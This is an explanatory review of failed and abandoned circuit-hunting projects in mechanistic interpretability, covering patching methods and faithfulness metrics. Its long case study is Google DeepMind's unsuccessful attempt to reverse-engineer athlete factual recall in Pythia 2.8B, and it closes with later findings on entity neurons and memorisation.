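# Negative results and abandoned projects in circuit interpretability research

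## What a circuit hunt is and how it can fail

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research concerned with explaining how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in terms a person can follow. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until the outputs are good, and the developers generally do not know what procedure the weights carry out. One common way to find out is to pick a single behaviour, look for the small part of the network that produces it, and describe that part as an algorithm. This part, called a circuit, is a subset of the model's components and the connections between them that researchers claim produces the behaviour. A circuit hunt is a research project to find and explain the circuit behind one behaviour.

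Many circuit hunts fail. Some yield a negative result, meaning the researchers find that a hypothesis was false or that a method did not do what they wanted. Others are abandoned. To judge either outcome, a reader needs to know what the researchers did at each step and what kind of object they studied.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the language models that researchers study this way are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

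$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of that layer's attention heads and $f_i^l$ the output of its MLP. An attention head moves information between positions: for each token it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of their contents. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a layer of neurons. The running total $h$ is the residual stream.

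Every component reads from this total and adds to it, so a head in layer 2 can feed an MLP in layer 9 directly. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph with an edge from each component to every later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of the early hunts, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, counted some 32,000 edges in it, treating each head as having three separate inputs.

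### The steps of a hunt

The steps of a circuit hunt are easiest to see in one that worked. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) started by observing that GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits above 32. They built a dataset of 10,000 sentences from this template, with 120 nouns in place of "war". They left out some years, such as 1700, because the model reads them as a single token. They scored the model by the probability it gave to valid end years minus the probability it gave to invalid ones. The full model scored 81.7%.

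Next they wrote contrasting prompts by changing the last two digits of the start year in each sentence to 01. Nearly every end year is valid after a start year like 1701, so the start year in these prompts gives almost no information about which end years are valid.

The researcher then scores components, usually by activation patching. This involves running the model on the original ("clean") prompt and on the contrasting ("corrupt") one, then running it again with one internal activation replaced by its value from the other run. If the output changes, that component carries something that differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies components that deal with the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version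 of the sentence identifies those that track the language. Patching can't detect components that treat both prompts alike, so the choice of contrast limits what a hunt can find.

Noising patches corrupt values into the clean run to test whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while denoising patches clean values into the corrupt run to test whether the component is enough to restore it. Ablation is blunter: the researcher removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset, and measures how much the behaviour degrades. These methods require a model run per component or edge, so many teams use gradients instead. Attribution patching, according to the software paper *CircuitKIT* (2026), estimates the importance of every edge in a single forward and backward pass.

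The researchers then used the scores to cut down the graph. Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the output and kept the last four MLPs and seven attention heads. Conmy and colleagues automated this pruning with an algorithm called ACDC, which deletes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. On the greater-than task, it kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

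The next step measures faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit, run with the rest of the model ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the task score, $C$ the circuit, $G$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the ablated one. Values can fall outside that range. The greater-than circuit recovered about 90% of the original score. When Hanna and colleagues instead corrupted only the circuit, the score fell to −36.6%.

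A circuit's measured faithfulness depends heavily on which edges researchers leave active during the test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two common versions of the test. One keeps only the selected edges, and the other, looser version keeps every outgoing edge of any component with a selected edge. The looser version raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

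### From subgraph to explanation

At this point Hanna and colleagues had a list of eleven components, the connections between them, and a good score, but they did not yet know how the model compares years. The list would fit equally well whether the heads fetch the start year and the MLPs do the comparing, or the heads do the comparing and the MLPs only amplify the result.

To choose between these explanations, they had to study each part by hand. They found that, at the end of the sentence, the heads attend to the start year. They then translated each component's output into the words it favours. The heads favour the start year itself, "32", while MLPs 9 and 10 favour the years above it and MLP 11 favours roughly the fifty years that follow. So the heads carry the number to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs turn it into a preference for larger numbers. The faithfulness test had established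 none of this. ACDC, by Conmy and colleagues, automates the search for the subgraph but leaves people to explain it.

There may also be more than one good subgraph. Patching shows that a set of components is sufficient to shift the behaviour, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). Researchers often then describe that set as *the* mechanism, a claim that needs further evidence.

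Explaining what each component does is also the least standardised part of a hunt. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a loop in which researchers guess a component's function from intuition, design a custom experiment, and try again until they are satisfied. Papers usually present only the final description, so most failed guesses go unreported even when the hunt succeeds.

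Part of the difficulty is that heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so any single label for a whole neuron fits badly. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so the features overlap. A feature is a property of the input that a person could name, such as "this text is French".

Researchers use sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, to try to separate the features. An SAE is a small network whose encoder turns a model's activation into a much longer list of feature values, almost all of them zero, and whose decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and total feature activity. A transcoder has the same structure but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so researchers can put it in the layer's place. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature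 reads from one layer and writes to many later ones. Attribution graphs, which trace the influences between features on a single prompt, build on cross-layer transcoders.

Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gao and colleagues inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, and performance dropped to that of a model trained with 10% of the pretraining compute. A circuit hunt that uses SAE features as its components can miss whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

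### Five kinds of failure

A hunt can fail because no small subgraph exists. Researchers then find that the graph is faithful only if they loosen the threshold until it is large. The result is a distributed circuit, one spread over so many components, each contributing a little, that no short description of it has been found. Such failures rarely appear in the literature, since there is no diagram to print, and those that do may be mentioned only in an appendix. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models get closing brackets wrong, notes in an appendix that gradient-based searches "did not yield circuits with reasonable faithfulness scores" in early exploration, though this is a finding about a search method that needs little compute, not about the network itself.

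In other hunts, the search finds a compact and faithful subgraph, but nobody can work out what its parts do. The result can still be published as an apparent success, with a diagram, a score and labels on the few components that made sense. Papers about automated discovery aim only to find the subgraph, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone tried to explain its parts and gave up.

An explanation can also hold only on the prompts used to find it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching supports no claims beyond those prompts, and Rai, Geva and Yao measured how often circuits carry over to others. They made 32 variants of four standard tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, then searched for a circuit on each variant and tested it on the related ones. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits carried over in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in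 7. One task, entity binding, gives the model a list of objects in boxes and asks what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A paper that tested only one template would therefore report a high score and miss the failure. The overall rate mostly reflects entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, while on simple sequence completion every circuit carried over.

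Another team may also contradict the result. Sharkey and colleagues list cases where different analyses of the same phenomenon led to different interpretations, including a 2023 account by Chughtai and colleagues that groups led by Stander and by Wu later disputed. Researchers have also reanalysed the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the field's standard test case, in which a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This kind of failure is the most visible because the team that finds the problem can publish it. But the earlier paper stays unchanged, so someone who reads only that paper won't learn of the dispute.

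Finally, the researchers may stop because they run out of time, change jobs, or decide that another behaviour looks more promising. Readers then learn nothing about the attempt unless one of the researchers writes a forum post. Published work gives a skewed picture of how hard circuit hunts are. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, and that attempts on arbitrary circuits have gone less well.

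### Why a failure is hard to read

When a team searches for the circuit behind a behaviour and finds nothing it can explain, the method may have been too weak, the researchers may have missed something, or the network may contain no simple structure for that behaviour. Outside readers can't tell these cases apart.

Researchers can easily show that a circuit-finding method is weak by testing it on transformers whose algorithm they already know. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on two such models, made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a transformer's weights. ACDC did poorly on both when they patched with activations from corrupted inputs. It recovered both circuits perfectly when they patched with zeros instead, so the earlier failures came from the patching setting and not from a missing circuit.

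The direction of patching can also cause a hunt to miss components. If either of two components is enough for a behaviour, noising misses both, because corrupting one leaves the other to produce the behaviour. Denoising misses both when the behaviour needs both, since restoring only one changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on real models in which backup components compensate for about 70% of the effect lost when researchers disrupt the original, which makes an important component look minor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, adds that a restored clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted context around it.

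Researchers can also miss a circuit that is there. This failure is harder to identify because it shows only once somebody finds the circuit. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic). People do this with simple carries, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms. A team looking for carries would have found no clear structure, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

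A circuit hunt can also fail because the researchers mistake two tasks for one. Rai, Geva and Yao mixed arithmetic and entity-binding prompts in equal parts and ran a standard circuit search on Llama-3.1-8B. It returned one circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 15% were shared with only the arithmetic circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, and 28% with both. Anyone who tried to explain that circuit as a single algorithm would fail, even if the part for each task were simple. Rai, Geva and Yao knew about the mixture because they had made it, but a similar mixture in an ordinary dataset could go unnoticed.

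Recent work has strengthened the case that there is no simple structure to find. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for an IOI subgraph, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 4.1% of their combined edges, yet each was 100% accurate with everything else set to zero. They conclude that computation in these models is dense and distributed, with many partly redundant mechanisms, and offer a proof that this follows from superposition under mild assumptions.

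The reported results leave some doubt about how the intact model works. Removing the first subgraph cut accuracy to 46%, roughly chance, although nearly all of the second subgraph was still in place. A set of edges that does the task alone may therefore do something else when the rest of the model is active, and an optimiser choosing among 32,000 edges may build a working route that the model does not normally use.

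Makou and colleagues interpret a similar pattern in the opposite way. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using prompts with rarer or more common words. The circuits differed in structure, but edges specific to one group of prompts also worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. On this view, there is one computation, and the search algorithm returns a different circuit for it each time. The two studies don't settle which interpretation is right because they used different tasks and methods, with Chen and colleagues deliberately steering their searches toward different circuits.

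A failed search cannot prove that a simple structure is absent, but it is stronger evidence if the researchers first show that their method would have found one. Makou and colleagues did this for their claim that the models handle rare and common words with the same computation. They trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules, confirmed by direct ablation in six of them that the rules relied on different components, and checked that their search detected the difference. They also calculated that their test could miss an accuracy advantage below 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. Without such a check, a team that gives up on a behaviour cannot tell whether the search failed because of its tools, its guesses or the network.

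## Google DeepMind's attempt to reverse-engineer factual recall

In December 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a detailed series of five forum posts about a circuit search it had abandoned. The posts describe the hypotheses the team tested, the results that ruled most of them out, and why the team suspected that the network was more of an obstacle than the team's tools.

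The Google DeepMind team wanted to know how a language model looks up a fact. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, continues with "basketball". Many people are called Michael and many are called Jordan, so the model has to combine the two names and retrieve a fact it memorised in training. The team hoped to explain this step from the weights, neuron by neuron.

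The DeepMind team chose factual recall because they expected it to involve superposition. Most of the circuits researchers had explained by then ran through a few attention heads, and they had made little progress on MLP layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. Factual recall looked like a good place to find a distributed circuit with a clear purpose. A model can learn the rule for indirect object identification once, but there are always more facts to learn, so training rewards packing them tightly. Facts about different people also rarely interfere with each other, since the model never has to recall Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's at the same token.

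### Cutting the model down to five layers

The team took a large list of athletes from Wikidata and kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom Pythia put more than 50% probability on the right sport. This kind of filter can include players whose sport the model only guessed. If the model knew nothing about a thousand players and picked one of the three sports at random for each, about 333 of its answers would be right. The researchers set the threshold at 50% to limit this problem, but thought that some bias probably remained. Each prompt opened with a worked example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", which shows the model that a sport should follow, without favouring any of the three.

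Because of the filter, the full model scores 100% on these athletes. The team then replaced one part of the model after another with something simpler and recorded how far the score fell.

The team started at the output and patched each component in turn. Only a few attention heads pushed the final prediction directly towards the right sport, and these heads mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name. The most important was head 20 in layer 16, and the next five got much of their effect from its output. So the sport was already present at the name, in a form that a single head could extract. When the team replaced everything after that point with a linear classifier, accuracy fell only to 98%. The classifier computes one weighted sum per sport, and the team built its weights from that head and the model's output layer.

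Next they applied the same classifier to earlier layers, and it already reached about 90% accuracy after layer 6. The rest of the prompt hardly mattered, as the classifier did almost as well when the model saw only the name. The attention heads from layer 2 onwards also made little difference, and the team replaced their outputs with averages. With both simplifications, accuracy was 94% if they kept enough MLP layers and 85% if they stopped at layer 6. Ablating MLP 1 as well lowered the 85% to 81%. The lookup failed when they ablated the attention heads in layer 0 or layer 1, because those heads carry information about the first name to the surname. For athletes with a one-token first name and a one-token surname, the team could replace even those two layers with a sum of two vectors, one for each name.

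This left a stack of five MLPs, layers 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons. It takes the sum of two name vectors and outputs three numbers, one per sport. On the filtered two-token names it picked the right sport 86% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. Stopping at layer 6 was partly arbitrary. Accuracy rose fairly continuously with each extra layer, so the team could have chosen almost any endpoint between layers 4 and 15, though the gains began to shrink after about layer 5.

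By the usual measures the project was going well. The team had found a small part of a pretrained model that did the task and had a faithful account of what came before and after it. But they had chosen the task to learn how the part that held the facts worked, and they still did not know.

### Two guesses about the lookup

Recalling an athlete's sport is like looking up an entry in a table. Finding the entry for Michael Jordan requires a logical AND, since the first name must be Michael and the surname must be Jordan. A linear function of the two names can't do this, so the non-linear neurons must be involved. The team proposed two hypotheses about how they are involved, and stated both in a strong form so that experiments could contradict them.

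They called the first guess single-step detokenization, after the researchers' word for combining several tokens into one concept. A single neuron can compute an AND. Take a ReLU, a neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. The expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{is\_michael} + \text{is\_jordan} - 1)$$

equals 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everybody else. Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smooth version of the same function. One neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so under this guess each neuron serves many athletes and each athlete has many neurons. A neuron that serves Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to "Tim Jordan", but every neuron serves a different set of athletes, so these false alarms would wash out in the total.

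This guess leads to two predictions that are easy to check. If every neuron reads directly from the name and writes directly to the answer, none of the five layers should depend on another. And because the AND is the same whatever the question, the same neurons should matter for every fact about a given person.

The other guess, hash and lookup, starts from a problem with the input. Suppose a neuron in the first of the five layers is meant to detect basketball players. Its input is a weighted sum over the first-name vector and the surname vector, so its scores $s$ obey

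$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If both names on the left push the neuron over its threshold, at least one of the names on the right must do so too. The model could avoid this by first scrambling each name into a vector almost unrelated to the vectors of similar names, as a hash function does. Later layers could then match the scrambled vectors against stored ones and read off the sport.

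In the strong form of this guess, the early layers would handle famous and unknown names in the same way, because a hash function treats all inputs alike. They would carry no information about sport, which would appear suddenly when the lookup layers begin. The model can use different neurons for different facts about one person.

### How single-step detokenization failed

Google DeepMind's team tested whether the five MLP layers work in parallel by cutting the connections between them. For each pair, they replaced the earlier layer's contribution to the later layer's input with its average and left the earlier layer's other effects unchanged. Performance dropped significantly, most of all when the path started at MLP 2. Later layers therefore use the output of earlier ones, but the team acknowledged that this is weaker evidence against parallel computation than it looks. If MLP 2 always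 did something fixed, such as doubling the surname vector, later layers could come to depend on it, and averaging it away would hurt them even though MLP 2 had computed nothing of interest.

To test whether the same neurons are used to recall different facts about an athlete, the team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that Pythia could complete, including his sport, team, league, shirt number, NBA draft year and the film *Space Jam*. They set each neuron in MLPs 2 to 6 to its average over all the athletes, one neuron at a time, and recorded how the probability of each right answer changed. If the same neurons served all nine facts, a neuron that mattered for one would matter for the others. The correlations were very low. Only the draft year (1984) and the year he played at the Olympics (1992) showed a moderate correlation, which the researchers guessed was because both answers are years.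 One athlete is a small sample, and a model can compensate for the loss of a single neuron in ways that distort the measurement, but the result is still inconsistent with the strong form of the hypothesis.

The most elaborate test asked whether the neurons that write the sport compute the AND themselves. It relied on a quantity the team called the non-linear excess. Let $A$ mean that the first name is Michael and $B$ that the surname is Jordan, and let $E$ be a neuron's average value over the names in question. The excess is

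$$E(A, B) - E(\text{not }A, B) - E(A, \text{not }B) + E(\text{not }A, \text{not }B)$$

For a neuron that outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everybody else, this gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. An OR gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and anything linear in the two names gives 0. The team measured this excess both before and after the GELU. Before the ReLU, the value of the ReLU neuron above is 1 for Michael Jordan, 0 for Keith Jordan or Michael Smith, and −1 for Keith Smith, so the excess is 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. After the ReLU the excess is 1, so this neuron created the AND. A neuron that only amplifies an existing "this is Michael Jordan" signal has an excess of 1 both before and after, so the change is 0.

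The researchers computed the averages from every pairing of about 100 first names and 100 surnames. For Michael Jordan, this gives about 10,000 names with neither "Michael" nor "Jordan", about 100 with each alone, and one with both. They weighted each neuron's gain in excess by its direct effect on head 20 of layer 16, added these up for each athlete, and compared the sum with the total excess that reached the classifier. Under single-step detokenization the two should be about equal. The median ratio was about 23%, so for a typical athlete most of the AND came from earlier layers. The researchers called this strong evidence but didn't want to rely on it too heavily, because the measure takes differences of differences of differences and they had wavered over how to filter and aggregate the neurons. They say the result held across their choices.

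### How far hash and lookup survived

A simpler experiment contradicted the strong form of hash and lookup. The team trained a linear probe, a classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, to predict the sport after each layer. They trained it on 80% of the names and tested it on the rest, using ten random splits. If the early layers only scrambled names, the probe should do no better than chance until the lookup began. It beat chance even on the raw sum of the name vectors, with about 50% accuracy, and then improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A larger step between layers 4 and 5 suggests some specialisation, but nothing like two clean stages.

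The team also combined first names and surnames to make unknown names, and found that the MLPs produced larger outputs for the names of real athletes. This happened even in MLP 1, which comes before the five layers in question.

One test gave some support to the hashing hypothesis. The team measured how far each MLP departs from linearity. They took two known names, such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, swapped the surnames, and measured the distance between the average output for the real pair and the average output for the swapped pair. They then divided this by the distance between the average output for the real pair and that for two arbitrary unknown names. A linear layer scores 0, and a layer whose output for "Michael Duncan" is no closer to the known names than its output for any unknown name scores 1. Most of the MLPs scored 0.6 to 0.7. Any non-linear layer will score above 0, so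 the team repeated the test with randomly shuffled weights, which scored only 0.2 to 0.4. Training seems to have made these layers scramble names more than they otherwise would, as hashing requires, though this doesn't show that scrambling is their main function.

The team also found one neuron with an obvious meaning, neuron 6045 in layer 5, which responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Its activation was higher for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time (a measure called ROC AUC, where chance is 50%). Setting the neuron to its average activation raised the full model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplified an existing baseball signal, because its input weights overlapped with the direction that head 20 converts into "baseball". When the researchers removed that overlap, the score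 was still 83%, so the neuron did more than amplify. It wasn't a pure baseball detector, since on Wikipedia text it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links".

One of the researchers was at first excited by an experiment on the baseball neuron but later judged its result illusory. He wanted to know whether the neuron used information specific to each player, as a lookup would, or a general "plays baseball" signal from earlier layers. The team took each athlete's activation, removed the part in the span of the other 1,500 or so athletes' activations, and fed the remainder to the neuron. The neuron still separated baseball players from the rest with a score of about 60%. Since the team had removed everything the athletes had in common, the remaining signal seemed to be specific to each player.

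This reasoning fails because the athletes' activations are noisy. Suppose that every baseball player's activation is a shared "baseball" direction plus a lot of random noise. The 1,500 noisy samples span about 60% of the 2,560 dimensions, but that space need not contain the whole baseball direction. Some of the shared signal survives the removal, and the neuron can respond to it. The result therefore fits both explanations. The team kept the experiment in the third post as a lesson and admitted in a footnote that a co-author thought the flaw had been obvious all along. In the first post's summary, however, they still present the result as possible evidence for lookup and don't mention the flaw. They told readers to treat the first post as the main body and skim the others, so readers who did this would come away with evidence that the team had withdrawn.

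That left a weaker version of hash and lookup, in which the early layers mostly scramble but also carry some information about sport, and the later layers strengthen it. The team thought their evidence broadly supported this version but said it was extremely hard to falsify, and none of the measurements they listed seems likely to have counted against it.

### Why the team stopped

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had "essentially given up" after six to seven person-months of full-time work. They had come to suspect that the mechanism might be fundamentally uninterpretable, but said they were far from ruling out an explanation. They recommended treating the early MLPs as a black box that turns a multi-token name into one vector, from which later layers can read the person's attributes. Researchers already think of token embeddings this way, as a lookup table with no internal mechanism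 to explain.

The fifth post tested a broader version of this idea, that early layers use only the last few tokens. The team compared activations on full texts with activations on the same texts cut to at most ten tokens. In the first layers, the cosine similarity between the two was above 0.9 but often below 0.95 (1 means that two vectors point the same way), and it fell with depth. So early layers mostly use nearby tokens, with exceptions, especially at punctuation and at words like "and" or "of".

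In the fourth post, Google DeepMind's team explained why it expected no structure. If points are coloured red or blue at random, a network can learn the colours only by memorising every point. If the colours form a checkerboard, the network can learn the squares and then guess the colour of a point it has never seen. The team called a property like "in the third square" a macrofeature, because many examples share it, and a property like "is Michael Jordan" a microfeature, because it picks out only one.

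In a pure memorisation task, no available macrofeature helps to predict the answer. If one did, the network could use it to generalise. The intermediate values in a network that solves the task can therefore only be irrelevant macrofeatures, such as "the first name is George", or arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on. Listing these outputs describes the neuron exactly but doesn't explain it. A circuit explanation needs intermediate steps that mean something to a person, and the only complete explanation here is the table of inputs and outputs.

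The argument is sound for pure memorisation, almost by definition, but looking up an athlete's sport isn't quite pure memorisation. The probe reached 50% on the raw names, so the names alone carry some information about the sport. The team recognised a middle category called memorisation with rules of thumb. English plurals are an example, because adding "s" usually works but speakers have to memorise exceptions like "children". Interpretable features can exist for the rules but not for the exceptions. The team thought the athletes were close to pure memorisation, because the model did far better than they would expect from such rules.

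The argument also doesn't rule out that the lookup is organised in a way a person could describe, even though its intermediate values mean nothing. Each neuron might, for example, be a weak predictor, with the neurons' combined outputs giving a good answer. Hash and lookup is itself a description of this sort. The team's objection was practical. They had no efficient way to search through such hypotheses, and for each one they ruled out, similar ones remained that were often harder to test. They also doubted that the answer would be very useful.

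Two weaknesses in the evidence limit how much the failure proves. The team studied 1,500 facts in a network of 50,000 neurons, far too few facts to determine what the neurons do, as they acknowledged. They also hadn't tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They guessed, reasonably but without testing it, that an SAE would find features for first names, surnames, sports and perhaps individual people, but wouldn't show how the weights map some features to others. If the features don't line up with single neurons, understanding that mapping requires understanding every neuron in a layer.

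### The toy models that nobody saw

The best evidence for the team's pessimism would have come from a toy model they described in the first post, with one or two MLP layers that map pairs of integers to random labels. They knew all the data and could generate as much as they liked, so a shortage of facts could not explain any difficulty in interpreting it. They said the toy model was no easier to interpret than Pythia and referred readers to the fourth post.

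The fourth post contains no such experiments. A commenter, LawrenceC, asked whether part of the post was missing. On 5 January 2024 he edited his comment to say the researchers had told him privately that they had run several toy experiments but left them out because the results were all negative. Nobody from the team posted this explanation publicly, so it rests on his account.

By then the project's whole purpose was to report a failure, yet the omission removed the part that other researchers could most easily have checked. Readers can't tell how many toy models the team trained, how large they were or which methods the team tried on them, so anyone who wanted to try the same thing had to start from scratch. These details matter because failing to find structure is much stronger evidence after fifty attempts with good methods than after three quick ones.

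LawrenceC's view was close to the team's. He noted that large models can recite the arbitrary strings that dataset makers plant in their files to detect copying, which is memorisation with no structure. He put most of his remaining hope for ambitious interpretability in uses that don't require understanding factual recall. He suggested that anybody continuing the work should build more toy models of memorisation and perhaps run SAEs on the problem, even if this only confirmed that they don't help.

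Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, suggested retraining the five layers with a single athlete's sport changed and a penalty on any other change to the weights, then seeing which weights had moved. Repeating this for many athletes would show how widely the network spreads each fact. Neel Nanda, who led the project, replied that an optimiser might leave the old fact in place and add a new one in another layer to cancel it, which would look the same as a true edit in the output. He thought this had already happened with ROME, a well-known method for editing facts, which later work found to insert a stronger fact over the old one.

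Nanda also reviewed the project when the forum looked back on posts from 2023. "Ex post, I consider our results fairly negative," he wrote, though he still thought the idea had been worth trying. He concluded that this kind of reverse-engineering was "cursed" and that researchers should pursue other approaches, such as transcoders. He credited the project with moving him away from ambitious interpretability, and his team's later strategy also moved away from it. He praised the circuit analysis and some of its methods, such as using probes to see where information first appears, but he had seen little work that built on the project and thought it had taken much longer than it should have. The review is useful partly because he assessed the quality of the work separately from the value of the result, and few abandoned projects get a public assessment of either.

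### Later findings on factual recall

The team had considered a lookup with one neuron for each entity, which a person could easily follow, but set it aside as highly inefficient. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) reported something close to it. They searched seven models for single MLP neurons that stand for one entity, such as Barack Obama or Paris. For 200 popular entities, they wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked every neuron by how strongly and consistently it responded at the last token of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities.

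They then tested whether these neurons affect the model's recall. When they flipped the sign of the Obama neuron's activation and tripled its size, the model's score on facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score on facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. By this test, 131 of the 200 neurons specifically affected recall of facts about their own entity. For the reverse test, they replaced the name in a question with the letter X, gave X the activation of an average entity, and switched on the neuron for the missing entity. Among 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer appeared in its top five guesses 63.3% of the time. With no neuron switched on, or with the wrong one, this happened 1.8% of the time.

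These results are hard to reconcile with the Michael Jordan experiment, in which different facts about one man depended on different neurons. The two teams used different models, and Yona and colleagues didn't test Pythia. Their interventions were also much more extreme. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average removes its normal contribution, whereas multiplying it by −3 puts the model in a state it would never reach on its own. In the reverse test, they tried strengths of up to 200 times the usual value and reported the best one for each entity, which they admit may overstate the result. They also used only two prompts per entity. A neuron that can steer the model under these interventions may still play a modest part in ordinary recall.

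Their choice of entities made the problem easier too. Many are places with one-word names, for which the model doesn't need to combine a first name with a surname. In the ablation test, 56 of the 82 places passed, compared with 26 of the 48 people. In their list, "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid" share a neuron, as do "Japan" and "Empire of Japan", which suggests that some neurons respond to the last word of a name and not to the entity. But "FBI" and its full form also share a neuron, as do versions of "Paris" in several scripts, which points the opposite way.

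Yona and colleagues found a weaker effect outside the Qwen family. The second column gives the number of entities, out of 200, whose neuron passed the ablation test. The third gives how many of those also passed a test of switching neurons on, which here used up to five neurons per entity.

| Model | Passed ablation | Also passed switching on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
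| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo, suppressing a neuron also damaged recall of the control entity, so even the 23 successes there are less clean than Qwen's.

The paper still weakens the 2023 conclusion in one respect. "Is Barack Obama" is an intermediate step with a meaning, and in at least one model a researcher can find it in a single neuron, where Nanda and colleagues expected dense mixtures. Nanda's team claimed that one neuron per entity would be inefficient, which may be true for the thousands of minor athletes but not for the most famous names, since a model has room for those. However, Yona and colleagues don't explain how the weights make the neuron respond to Obama, or how later layers get from it to his wife's name. They describe the neurons as access points to distributed circuits, and the 2023 team's goal of explaining those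 circuits remains unmet in their paper.

Another line of work bears on whether an efficient lookup table has to be unreadable. Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, builds MLPs that store facts by design, without training them on examples. Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025) reports constructions that transformers can use for factual recall, and Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025) claims that for some embeddings they need no more space than information theory requires. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) gives a simple picture of how such a layer works. It stores a key $k_i$ for each fact and a value $v_{f(i)}$ for its answer, and for a query $q$ it returns

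$$\sum_i K(k_i, q)\, v_{f(i)}$$

where $K$ measures similarity. When the query matches a stored key, that term is large, the others are small, and the sum collapses onto the right answer. This only works if different keys look dissimilar to the layer, which is the property that hashing was meant to provide in the 2023 guess. So a compact lookup table can have a short description. It doesn't follow that training produces one like it, and the individual neurons in such a layer could look as meaningless as Pythia's did.

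Some researchers have looked for memorisation in the weights rather than the neurons. *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, measures how sharply a model's errors change as its weights move in a given direction. Directions that hold memorised content are nearly flat, because moving along them affects very few examples, while shared computation lies in more sharply curved directions. Goodfire uses this difference to suppress memorised text. The work suggests that researchers can at least partly separate memorisation from the rest of the network, which supports the 2023 advice to isolate it, but it doesn't explain how a model looks up any single fact.

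In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues use a model's weights, without running it, to study the step that combines tokens into words. They criticise earlier work for relying on patching, which requires researchers to choose particular inputs and components in advance. The criticism applies to the 2023 project, in which Nanda's team tested its hypotheses on one set of athletes and drew its most direct evidence about shared neurons from a single athlete. Independent researchers have since returned to toy models of memorised facts, the part of the project that Nanda's team never published.

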